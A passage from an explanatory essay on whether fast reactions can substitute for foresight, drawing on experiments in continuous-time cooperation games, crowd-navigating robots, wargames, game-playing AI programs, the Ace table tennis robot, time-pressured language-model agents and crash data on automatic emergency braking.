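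Friedman and Oprea chose some assumptions of their theory to fit these results, so a second set of sessions was a fairer test. They kept one payoff set (18 and 4) and varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60. The theory predicted that cooperation would fall in a straight line as the rounds got longer, and it fell almost exactly that way. With two or four rounds, cooperation never got started. With 60 one-second rounds, it came close to the level seen when players could switch freely. Since only the delay changed, this is good evidence that the delay caused the drop in cooperation.

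Later researchers also removed the players' natural reaction lag. *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* tested the theory in a simple timing game and reported very large differences between continuous play and play in rounds.

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) ran five versions of the game with 240 people, mostly students in Bologna. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second, and each played 23 games against different partners. Each player earned 1 point a second when both cooperated and nothing when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 2 points a second and the partner lost 2. In games lasting exactly 60 seconds, the median player cooperated 91% of the time from the 13th game on, in line with the Santa Cruz results.

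Practice also made cooperation last longer. It broke down an average of 17.7 s before the end in the first six of these games, but only 7.1 s before the end in the last five. In games with separate rounds, by contrast, players usually learn to defect earlier, as backward induction predicts.

Players cooperated less when games ended at random, even though they had enough reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, players who can't know when a game will end have enough reason if its expected length is more than twice the reply delay, which is only 2 s for someone who takes a full second to reply. When random games lasted 20 s on average, the median cooperation rate over all 23 games was 47%, compared with 79% when games lasted exactly 20 s. Bigoni and colleagues attributed the difference to learning. Some random games were so short that defecting from the start earned more, so players took longer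 to discover that cooperation usually earned more. They concluded that when replies are fast, incentives matter less than whether players manage to coordinate on cooperating.

These experiments matched people with people, so the two sides were about equally fast. A difference in speed would matter because each side's temptation to defect depends on the other's delay. In one of Friedman and Oprea's games, a player gained a fraction of a penny by switching to defection and back before the partner could react, then did it many more times until the partner noticed and defected. A machine that switched in 50 ms could do this to a person constantly. The machine's quick replies would deter the person from defecting, but the person's slow replies would do little to deter the machine.

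Cooperation between fast players can also harm everyone else. In the early 1990s, a computerised system let US airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea report that, according to the US Department of Justice, the system helped the airlines keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

### Actions that are hidden or irreversible

The players in these experiments could see exactly what their partners were doing. Bigoni and colleagues, citing a theoretical result by Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), warn that imperfect monitoring may limit or eliminate cooperation between players who act frequently.

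Suppose two companies share a water supply, and each can judge the other's use only from a noisy gauge. Over one second, cheating shifts the reading by about as much as the noise does. The shift grows in proportion to time, but the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so after 9 s the shift is three times the size of the noise and fairly clear. A company that retaliated after 0.1 s would be acting on a shift about a third the size of the noise and would often punish an innocent partner. A faster computer would not help, because the cheating takes about 9 s to become observable. The cheat can therefore expect to go unpunished for those 9 s plus the other company's latency.

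A player's motives can also be hidden. When one of Friedman and Oprea's players broke off cooperation early, the partner couldn't tell whether it was a slip, a test of the partner's attention or an attempt at exploitation. This hardly mattered, because most partners copied the defection at once and waited. In 82% of these cases the defector resumed cooperating first, and 85% of the pairs eventually returned to cooperation.

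This worked because each defection did so little damage. The inequality assumes that the injured player can still reply and that the rest of the game is still worth playing. If a single move could disable the other player, even the quickest reply would come too late. The player would need some idea beforehand of what the opponent intended, or would have to make sure in advance that the move was survivable.

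### Who gives way

Two people who meet in a corridor both want to pass and don't care on which side. If they react equally fast, they may step the same way, then both step back, and faster reactions only make them do this more often. They need a convention, or one of them has to stand still. Friedman and Oprea suggest that speed might also get in the way of taking turns. If a lone defector earned 24 points, two players would do best by taking turns exploiting each other, for an average of 12 each. In continuous time, they have no separate rounds to mark when to swap.

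A robot in a crowd faces this problem with many people at once. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, found that above a certain level of crowding, existing planning software judged every way forward unsafe, so the robot stopped or made needless detours, even though there was usually a way through. They argued that this happened because the software ignored people's willingness to make room. Other researchers had blamed uncertainty about where people would go.

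Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, imagined a robot that knew everyone's future path exactly. If those paths are fixed, each extra person leaves the robot less room, and its best route gets worse without limit as the crowd grows. Perfect forecasts therefore don't prevent freezing. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to block such a robot, although they would move apart if it approached.

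Trautman's solution was to predict the robot and the people together. The software starts with a separate forecast for each. It then adjusts the probability of every combination of paths, multiplying it by the following factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α·exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²)).

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they leave and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls to 0.01 if their paths would put them in the same spot. The most likely combinations are now those in which everyone bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own path from the most likely one. If someone doesn't give way, their observed movement gradually outweighs the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them.

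In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues compared several planners over 488 runs in which a robot travelled 6 m through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot wore a sun hat so that people would notice it. A planner that assumed people would not cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, which also estimated which food counter each person was heading for. A reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre, while the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control at close to one person per square metre. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot on every run, which probably affected how people moved, though the researchers tried to keep conditions the same for all the planners.

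Those who prefer worst-case guarantees can reply that some people will not have seen the robot, and that it may be too close to stop by the time it detects this. A collision can injure someone, which is worse than the nuisance of a robot that stands still. Trautman's evidence weakens this reply somewhat, because a planner that finds no safe path doesn't always stop. In one cafeteria run, the robot kept so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

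A designer could combine the two, using a cooperative model to choose the route and a worst-case filter to apply the brakes. However, the filter would require more clear space than a crowd usually leaves. The delivery robot in the earlier example needed 4.5 m at 2 m/s because it allowed for a person running at 3 m/s. Even at 0.3 m/s it would need 0.8 m, and with one person per square metre somebody is usually closer than that. To move at all, the robot would have to assume that nobody in the cafeteria is about to run at it. The guarantee would then depend on a modest assumption about people's behaviour.

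### Triggering a reflex on purpose

An adaptive opponent can exploit a fast, predictable response. Many websites lock an account after five wrong passwords, which stops an attacker from guessing. But anyone who knows a customer's username can lock that customer out by typing five wrong passwords. Locking the account more quickly would only make this easier.

The opponent in such cases is in the same position as the driver who kept to the middle of the road. The opponent knows the rule, so they can work out the reply to every move and choose the move whose reply is most useful to them. This benefits the opponent whenever the trigger takes few resources to produce and the response uses up many of the defender's. Decoys in missile defence work similarly, by drawing interceptors away from real warheads.

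A braking filter guarantees only that the robot will not hit anyone while it is moving. Its calculation leaves out whether the robot reaches its destination, so anyone can hold it up indefinitely by standing in front of it. This does not contradict the theory of pursuit and evasion, in which an opponent gains nothing by studying the best strategy, because that result covers only what the designer counted as harm. If the designers counted lost time too, they would have to decide how long the robot should wait and what it should do next, and the answer might depend on whether the person is lost, curious or planning a theft.

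Defenders can also make false triggers harder to cause, or require a second piece of evidence before responding. If a site requires a code from the account holder's phone before it counts a wrong password, a stranger can no longer lock the holder out by entering wrong passwords. But extra checks use up some of the time available to respond, so they suit login pages better than missile defense.

### Mutual alarm

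Reflexes are most dangerous when two opponents can trigger them in each other. Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may still shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied this to nuclear forces and blamed much of the danger on weapons that reward haste. Suppose a country would lose 60 by striking first, whatever the other side was planning, and 100 by being struck first. If it cares only about these losses, it should wait if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 60%. Now suppose new weapons make a first strike more effective, so that the country would lose only 20 by striking first. The threshold falls to 20%, and a doubtful radar reading that would once have been harmless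 might now start a war. The other side can work this out too, so it has more reason to be alarmed.

Faster reactions could make a missile standoff safer or more dangerous. A country that can launch its missiles before an attack destroys them has less to fear from waiting. But it would have to launch on a warning that might be false, with little time to check, and faster enemy weapons would leave even less time. It is safer to prepare forces that can survive a first strike, as Schelling preferred, because a country that has them doesn't need to react quickly and can take the time to find out what has happened.

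RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to study what happens when machines make some of these decisions. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game. Players also set the machines to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down.

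A single wargame shows that something can happen in one scenario with one group of players, but it gives very little evidence of how often it would happen. Even if wargames were a random sample of possible crises, one escalation in one game would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as low as 5%. There was also no second run with slower machines, so nobody can tell whether the same players would have escalated anyway. The RAND researchers called their report exploratory and recommended wargaming more scenarios.

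Larger studies have varied things other than speed. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used a series of games with participants who had at least ten years of national security experience, and varied how much the players knew. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, but a language model differs from an expert in much more than speed. To measure the effect of speed on escalation, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times and change only how quickly the machines respond.

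## Experiments that change a machine's reaction time

In games and sports, researchers can run the same contest again with a slower machine, which they could not do in the RAND wargame. Some researchers add a delay to a machine that is already trained, which measures how much its existing skills rely on speed. Others train the machine with the delay so that it can learn to compensate. Training with the delay is the better test of whether a task needs speed at all.

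### Racing alone and racing people

GT Sophy, a program built by Sony AI, drives cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained it by trial and error over more than 45,000 hours of driving in the game (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). It received the exact position and speed of every nearby car and a map of about the next 6 s of travel. Ten times a second it chose how to steer and how hard to brake or accelerate, but it could not brake harder than a human player.

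GT Sophy took 23–30 ms to receive an observation and send back an action, while an often quoted figure for professional athletes is 200–250 ms. The researchers therefore retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms on Maggiore, the track where its lead over people was smallest. All three slowed versions still set superhuman lap times. Acting more than ten times a second also brought no substantial gain, although at ten actions a second, up to 100 ms can pass before the program registers an event.

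On an empty track, the map shows what is coming about 6 s in advance, so reacting faster helps no more than it did with the bends in the mountain biker's trail. The program's lead over people came largely from how it took the corners. When Igor Fraga, a former champion, tried to match it on another track, he often gained a little by braking later but then lost more because he couldn't carry as much speed through the corner.

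The researchers ran the delay test only with no other cars on the track, and racing against other cars proved harder. In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers and lost 86–70 on points over three races. The program already reacted several times faster than its opponents and had beaten three other top drivers in solo time trials. In a rematch that October, it won 104–52. Between the two events, the researchers improved the training, enlarged the network, adjusted its inputs and rewards, and chose a better mix of practice opponents. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell from the scores which one mattered. Faster reactions are unlikely to explain the improvement, since a larger network takes longer to run.

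Practice opponents matter because game-playing programs often train against copies of themselves, and a copy brakes for each corner at the same point as the original. A person may brake a fraction of a second earlier. Wurman and colleagues explain that a program trained only against copies is unprepared for this, so it runs into the back of the human's car and is penalized. Fast reactions are not enough to prevent this at racing distances. At 200 km/h, a car that starts braking 0.1 s after a car ahead that brakes equally hard needs a gap of 5.6 m to avoid touching it, and racing drivers may be only inches apart. The car behind therefore has to anticipate early braking or hang back.

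The researchers added older versions of GT Sophy and the game's slower built-in drivers to the practice races. They tested this choice in separate races against copies of the October version. Training only against the built-in drivers made GT Sophy too aggressive, and training against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive. Unlike the two matches, these tests isolate the effect of the practice opponents, but only in races against other programs.

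A program can also fail to learn a skill because its practice opponents never give it the chance. To overtake on a long straight, a driver first drives close behind another car, where air resistance is lower. If every practice opponent keeps to the right, the program learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on the left. A retired competitive driver helped the researchers identify situations like this, and they set up many variations of each.

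Even the winning version was weak at strategy. It overtook at the first chance on a straight, sometimes leaving enough road for the other driver to pass it back. It also fought to get past opponents who would soon have had to slow down for a penalty. Quicker reactions would not have corrected either mistake, because both came from ignoring what the other driver would do several seconds later.

### Fighting at human speed

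Players get much less warning in a fighting game than on a racetrack. In Super Smash Bros. Melee, two characters try to knock each other out, and the game updates 60 times a second. Programs with no added delay had already surpassed human professionals. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) asked how much of that ability would remain at human reaction speed. They held each action in a queue so that it took effect a fixed time after the program chose it, and they trained the programs with this delay.

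Scores against the game's built-in opponent fell sharply as the delay rose towards 250 ms. The researchers also tried delays of up to 333 ms on six Atari games. Scores fell significantly in five, and the results for the sixth, Ms. Pac-Man, were mixed.

The programs' input included their own queued actions but not the situation in which a new action would take effect. A character can be in any of more than 300 animation states, such as jumping, rolling or stunned, and the best move depends on the state. It also depends on distance, because an attack that would have hit may miss if the other character has moved slightly.

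Firoiu and colleagues then added a network that, like a predicting controller, compensates for the delay by predicting forward from the latest observation, one queued action at a time. They trained three programs against each other, all with the same delay. The one that predicted across the whole delay clearly beat both the one that predicted across half of it and the one that did not predict.

The researchers also tested the programs against Professor Pro, then the top player in the UK and 41st in the world. With a delay of 200 ms, the program without a predictor lost all six of its games, while one with a predictor won three and lost five. A program with a predictor and a delay of 233 ms won two and lost five. With so few games, there is about a 15% chance that all five wins would have gone to programs with a predictor even if the predictor made no difference. The contests between programs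 are therefore better evidence that prediction recovered part of the performance lost to delay.

The predictor treated the opponent as part of the environment and did not separately model what the opponent wanted. That may not matter much over a fifth of a second, since a character is often still finishing a move. Firoiu and colleagues suggested modelling the opponent's choices separately as a next step.

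Prediction also takes time. At a delay of 300 ms, the program had to predict nine steps ahead for every action and could no longer keep up with a live game.

### Capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag, and players can tag opponents, which briefly puts them out of play. The agents saw the game's picture and points, as a human player would. Pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of people experienced in such games.

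The agents were also faster and more accurate than people. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 ms on average, compared with 559 ms for people, and 80% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 48%. To see how much this mattered, the researchers impaired the agents' tagging without retraining them. With their accuracy lowered to the human level, the agents won less often, but still more often than people did. Slowing their successful tags from an average of 233 ms to 375 ms did not change their win rate, but slowing them to 448 ms reduced it to 85%.

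This suggests that quick tagging was not the main reason the agents won, but the test was narrow. People averaged 627 ms for a successful tag, so agents slowed to 448 ms were still faster than people. The researchers impaired only tagging, so the agents could move and turn as quickly as before. They also measured the effect against scripted bots, which are worse than people at exploiting a slower opponent.

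Two professional games testers learned to beat the agents without relying on speed. Playing against the same pair of agents on one complicated map, they mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their raids to avoid them. After six hours of practice they won consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games after twelve hours. The agents were equally fast in both tests, but on the fixed map the testers could learn the agents' habits, which the agents could not change during play.

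### A robot that plays table tennis

In April 2026, Sony AI published results in *Nature* for Ace, a robot arm that plays table tennis. *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players with an Autonomous Robot* (Duerr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first autonomous robot able to compete with elite players. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives its latency as 20.2 ms, compared with about 230 ms for elite players. Nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three sensors, which register only changes in the image, measure its spin.

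*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin et al., 2026) reports that the ball can exceed 20 m/s and often travels from one player to the other in less than 0.25 s. When the ball takes 0.25 s, Ace has about 230 ms left to move after its latency, and a person has about 20 ms. At 20 m/s, the ball covers 0.4 m before Ace responds and 4.6 m, more than the length of the table, before a person does. Elite players must therefore start moving for the fastest shots before they can react to the ball's flight, using what they know of the opponent's movements and habits. Most shots allow more time. The paper cites a study of top players' matches in which the average time between players was 0.66 s.

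If Ace watches only the ball, its speed has replaced the human skill of reading an opponent, although it may be using both if it also watches the opponent's body. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ace's cameras can track the player's body and racket. Mukai and colleagues describe controllers that use information about the ball and the opponent. But Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, told Sony AI that the system basically needs to estimate the ball's position and spin, and that the policy can then learn the task. These accounts leave unclear whether the policy that plays the rallies uses information about the opponent's body. An experimenter could test this by hiding the player's body from the cameras while leaving the ball visible, and checking whether Ace wins fewer points.

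Ace still has to predict where the ball will go, because a full swing and recovery takes it 0.8 s. It learned to do this in simulation, where a second network with perfect information about the game evaluated its play. Ace's policy received only realistic sensor readings, but it learned from those evaluations to anticipate the ball's path. Dürr said he had not thought this was possible.

Ace's tenfold advantage in latency did not immediately make it a professional-level player. In April 2025, Gizmodo reported, it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both against professionals, winning only one game. It beat its first professional in December. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists its results against eight professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won at least one match against seven of them, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five.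 Mukai and colleagues count nine professionals, eight of whom Ace defeated. Four of the nine sessions in Sony's table had official umpires, and the others were internal tests under the same rules.

Between Ace's losses and its wins, the time it needed to detect the ball fell from about 10 ms to 8.5 ms. A ball at 20 m/s travels 3 cm in the 1.5 ms saved. Sony AI also enlarged the policy network, added shots from earlier matches to the training, improved the physics simulation, fitted stronger motors and found better serves. As with GT Sophy, it is impossible to tell from the match results how much each change contributed. To measure how much Ace's performance depends on its latency, the team would have to test the same version in matches at several latencies, preferably retraining it for each one.

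One of the changes gave Ace more foresight. As the training shots approached professional level, the robot had less time to respond, so the team added a reward for moving early towards the place where it would hit the ball, with a larger reward when the arm was well placed to make the shot. Hirano noticed the result when playing against the robot, and said it seemed to be waiting wherever she played the ball.

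Serving relies on planning alone. Ace tosses the ball from a cup on its racket handle, then performs a swing that an optimiser computed beforehand in simulation. It does not adjust the swing to the toss. About 0.7 s after release, the ball is within roughly 1 cm of its expected position. Torrente and colleagues found that 54% of the simulated serves worked on the real robot. In matches against elite and professional players, up to 21% of serves won the point outright.

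Ace's record is weak evidence of how it would do against opponents who have had time to study it. Sony AI describes the professionals as playing Ace for the first time, and only one, Shiomi, appears on two dates. Ace won 75% of its matches against her in February and all of them three weeks later. The team tried to make Ace hard to study. During rallies it varies among nine combinations of aim and spin, and before each serve it picks one with a different spin from the last. Hirano said that with a person she could guess where they expected the next ball, but that she had no idea what the robot was thinking. Being hard to read may have given Ace an advantage in first meetings that was separate from its speed and that opponents could reduce with practice.

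### When thinking takes time

Language models generate text one token, or fragment of text, at a time, so an agent that reasons longer acts later. Most tests of language-model agents hide this delay because the environment pauses until the agent has finished. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while the agent reasons. In Freeway the agent crosses a road through traffic, in Snake it collects food without running into anything, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a scripted partner. If the agent has no action ready in time, the game makes a default move, such as continuing in the same direction.

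One kind of agent, which Wen and colleagues call reactive, had to decide within each step of the game but could still reason briefly. Another kind, the planning agent, could reason across several steps and then carry out a sequence of moves. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 1 and averaged 32 runs for every setting.

With 8,000 tokens of time per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on the easy games to 0.15 on the hard ones. Time pressure hurt the planning agent, whose score on games of medium difficulty fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000.

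In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food, entered a position it could not escape and collided three moves later. The planning agent recognised the trap, but the snake kept moving while it planned. The finished plan was based on the board as it had been two steps earlier, and following it drove the snake into a wall.

Wen and colleagues combined the two approaches in an agent called AgileThinker. One model plans continuously while a second chooses each move from the latest view of the game, and the second can read the first one's unfinished reasoning. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games got harder and from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time allowed got shorter. In the same game of Snake, it predicted the trap and moved toward safer food.

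Cutting a planner's reasoning short did not work. DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 0.01 when the researchers stopped it at the time limit, while DeepSeek's V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.39. R1's interrupted reasoning usually produced no action. Programs that R1 wrote to play for it worked in Freeway, where a simple rule is enough, but did worse than choosing moves directly in the other two games.

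AgileThinker runs two models at once, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation. Newer and faster models would also change the scores, because the results depend on how long a model takes to reason relative to how quickly the game changes. None of the games had an opponent. A hostile player could have waited for the planner to start reasoning and then changed the situation.

### Preparing responses in advance

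An agent can also do its thinking before it needs the answer. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, tested this on agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each trial, a prompt appeared asking for one of three keys and vanished after a set time. An ordinary agent sends a screenshot to a model and waits for an action, which typically took 567 ms. The alternative agent used the same model but had it prepare while the screen was quiet:

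1. The model wrote a list of possible prompts, with the key to press for each.
2. A simple program watched the screen and alerted the model when something changed.
3. The model picked the matching entry from the list, which typically took about 325 ms.
4. The program pressed the key, provided the deadline for that entry had not passed.

When the prompt stayed up for 650 ms, the prepared agent succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary one in 21. At 500 ms, the prepared agent succeeded in 28 and the ordinary one in none. Both almost always failed at 250 ms and almost always succeeded when they had a second or more. The researchers had first chosen 700 ms for their main comparison and found no significant difference. They then chose 650 ms before running new trials, and this time the difference was significant (*p* = 0.0018). A second model gave a similar result over 126 pairs of trials,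 succeeding 78% of the time with preparation and 34% without.

Foresight replaced speed in these trials, but the agent only had to list every key the prompt might ask for, not predict which one it would be. A safety filter's table similarly stores an answer for every state. Another agent prepared no answers in advance. It predicted two steps ahead while the prompt was on the screen, then took the first step. It scored zero because predicting slowed each decision from 411 ms to 484 ms.

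Dong and colleagues calculated from the model's usual planning time that the agent would need about 2.4 s of quiet before the prompt to prepare. With 0.5 s or 1 s it failed every trial, because the prompt arrived before the list was ready. With 2 s it did about as well as the ordinary agent, and with 4 s it succeeded in all 42 trials. A runtime guard that looks ahead before allowing an action also needs time to do so.

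Prepared responses can also turn a harmless delay into a wrong action. Another experiment used five possible prompts and varied how many entries the list of responses could hold. With room for exactly five, the agent never pressed a wrong key. With room for only one or two, the model wrote vague conditions such as "prompt visible", and the agent pressed a wrong key in 13 of 42 trials with one entry and 12 of 42 with two. With room for seven, the model filled the spare entries with catch-all rules, and the agent pressed a wrong key in 15 of 42 trials.

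The method works only if the agent can list the possible events and its responses beforehand. On 39 tasks from another benchmark, the prepared agent completed six and the ordinary agent completed seven. The four tasks that only the prepared agent completed had short deadlines and responses it could specify in advance. The five that only the ordinary agent completed needed several steps, or depended on a value or screen position that appeared late. An opponent could defeat a prepared agent by doing something not on its list.

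Dong and colleagues also collected 19 documented time limits from existing systems to see where such an agent would be useful. An ordinary agent is often too slow for limits under about a second, such as those for double-clicking, pressing a key to interrupt a computer's start-up or parrying a blow in a video game. Many on-screen notifications and pedestrian crossing signals last between 1 and 10 s, which is usually enough for a single response but can be tight for several. An ordinary agent is fast enough for limits of 10 s or more, such as those for entering one-time passcodes or the time that regulations give a driver to take over from an automated car, so preparing responses would bring little benefit there. The 19 limits are examples, not a sample of the dangers that machines face, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of those dangers leave less than a second.

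### Learning when to plan

An agent that can both react and plan has to decide which to do. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller to make that choice in five tasks where the aim was to reach a goal quickly. A reactive network chose a move instantly but had learned from only half of the task layouts. A planner searched ahead and worked on all of them, but more slowly. Each move took one unit of time, and planning a sequence added half a unit per move. The table gives the average total time, including planning, so lower is better.

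| Task | Learned switching | Always reacting | Best planner that never reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 |

The controller based its decisions on the distance to the goal, its own recent choices and a measure of the reactive network's uncertainty. The reactive network consisted of four networks trained on the same examples, and when they disagreed, the situation was probably unfamiliar. One task was a simplified version of Sokoban, in which mistakes are especially damaging. The average time to push the boxes in that task rose from 24.3 to 73.9 without the uncertainty measure, and to 110.7 without a record of the last few steps.

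The controller planned less when planning took longer. It also planned less when its moves sometimes went wrong at random, because a long plan then soon stops matching the situation. In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive network learned from the planner's moves during training. The controller used the planner less and less, and eventually not at all. By then the reactive network had absorbed the planner's foresight, as any trained policy can.

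These tasks made the choice easier than it would be in a dangerous situation. The planner had a perfect model of each task, no other agents were present, and nothing changed while it planned. Planning therefore took time but never put the agent at risk. On a road, the unfamiliar situations in which planning is most useful may also be those in which a car has no time to plan.

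## Road and air safety records

Many cars now have automatic emergency braking, which can react faster than the driver. The system monitors the road ahead with a camera, radar or both, and applies the brakes if a crash is close and the driver has not done enough to prevent it. A US vehicle standard in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, calls for such a system to brake when a collision with the vehicle ahead is "imminent", a term that engineers have to define numerically.

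### When to brake

The usual measure is the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car approaching a stationary one at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) from 20 m away has a time to collision of 1.5 s. This is the simplest kind of physical forecast, because it assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed. Some versions also allow for their present acceleration.

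A car closing at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* can avoid the crash only if its brakes take effect when the time to collision is at least *v*/(2*a*). With hard braking of 8 m/s², this minimum is 0.84 s at 30 mph and 1.56 s at 56 mph (25 m/s).

The system could brake earlier to be safe, but 1.56 s before impact an alert driver may still be planning to steer round the obstacle, since moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes only about 0.9 s. If the system waits until 1.0 s before impact, it will interrupt fewer drivers who were about to change lanes, but a car travelling at 56 mph will still hit the obstacle at about 34 mph. Even so, that collision has only a little over a third of the energy of one at full speed.

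False alarms matter because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose a driver has 10,000 harmless close approaches for every real emergency. A system that misjudges one harmless approach in a thousand would brake needlessly ten times for every time it was needed. Large, Harvey and colleagues note in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance* that false interventions become more likely as the time to collision gets longer, and that frequent false alarms annoy drivers and lower their trust. A driver who switches the system off gets no benefit from its speed. Designers therefore deliberately give up some of the time available for braking, because the system cannot tell early enough what the driver and everyone else will do.

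### What the crash records show

The largest study of these systems is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states, and identified 7.7 million crashed vehicles whose equipment was known.

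PARTS compared two kinds of rear-end crash, because cars with emergency braking may be driven more or less than cars without it, which would skew a simple count of crashes. Emergency braking should reduce how often a car hits the one in front, but should have little effect on how often it is hit from behind. The second kind of crash therefore roughly measures how much a group of cars is on the road.

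| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
| Without | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for the equipped cars. Some of that gap has other causes, since equipped cars are newer and may have different drivers. After adjusting for model year, driver age, weather and other factors, PARTS estimated that emergency braking reduced these crashes by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. The estimated reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023.

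If emergency braking makes a car stop so abruptly that others run into it, the number of crashes from behind goes up and this method makes the system look better than it is. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that a study using the mileage of individual vehicles found a similar reduction, 50% against 48% from the crash-based method, which makes this less worrying. PARTS didn't know whether drivers had left the system switched on, so a system in use may work better than these figures suggest.

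Emergency braking helped less in the worst crashes. According to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), it reduced rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 42%. PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems were not designed for. The braking formula is consistent with a smaller benefit at high speeds, because the time needed to stop rises in proportion to the closing speed.

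The limits of fast braking are clearer on ice. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) lists the share of equipped cars in each kind of crash by road surface. Calculated from those shares, the ratio of hitting to being hit was 58% lower for equipped cars than for unequipped cars on dry roads, but only 22% lower on ice or frost. These are raw figures, and snow may also have blocked some sensors. Still, prompt braking shortens only the distance a car travels before the brakes are applied, and the braking distance on ice is several times longer than on a dry road.

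### Why pedestrians benefit less

Many cars have a version of the system that also brakes for pedestrians. In the January 2025 study, PARTS estimated that this version reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and people on scooters, by 9%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 14%. The later injury study estimated a 10% reduction in such crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, with a wide interval of 1.5% to 17.8%.

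The pedestrian estimate also depends more on the adjustments. The raw counts suggest a reduction of about 26%, and the adjustments removed almost two-thirds of it, so a moderate error in them would matter more than it does for rear-end crashes. Still, the two confidence intervals are far apart, so the systems clearly prevent a smaller share of pedestrian crashes than of rear-end crashes. The crash records do not show why.

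One plausible reason is that a pedestrian can change their mind very late. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s can stop in about 0.35 s and a quarter of a metre. Suppose they are walking towards the path of a car 1.8 m wide travelling at 30 mph, and the system brakes only once they can no longer stop short of that path. They will then reach it in about 0.18 s. If the near corner of the car would hit them, the system has only that long, far less than the 0.84 s it needs. If the middle of the car would hit them, it has about 0.82 s, still slightly too little. A faster computer would not help in either case, because until that point the person could still have stopped. Only estimating what the person meant to do, or driving more slowly, would have gained the time. A car ahead is easier to forecast because it cannot leave the lane or stop in a quarter of a metre.

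The systems may also fail to detect people. The American motoring association AAA (2025) reports that pedestrian systems still have trouble in low light and with high-visibility clothing. The 2026 PARTS tables provide only weak evidence against darkness as the main problem, because the sample was too small to rule out an effect of light. If darkness were the main problem, equipped cars should be overrepresented among the cars that hit people at night. In the dark on unlit roads, 22.4% of the cars that hit people had the system, compared with 28.9% of the cars in the comparison group. In daylight, the figures were 26.5% and 32.4%.

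PARTS also found that 29.3% of the cars that hit people aged 15 to 19 had pedestrian braking, against about 25% for all ages. It suggests that teenagers may take more risks and so give the sensors less time. However, the figure was almost as high, at 28.8%, for people aged 65 and over, who are not known for taking such risks. The person's actions before the crash, such as crossing or standing on the pavement, made no significant difference, but detecting an effect of the size observed would have required a sample almost eight times larger.

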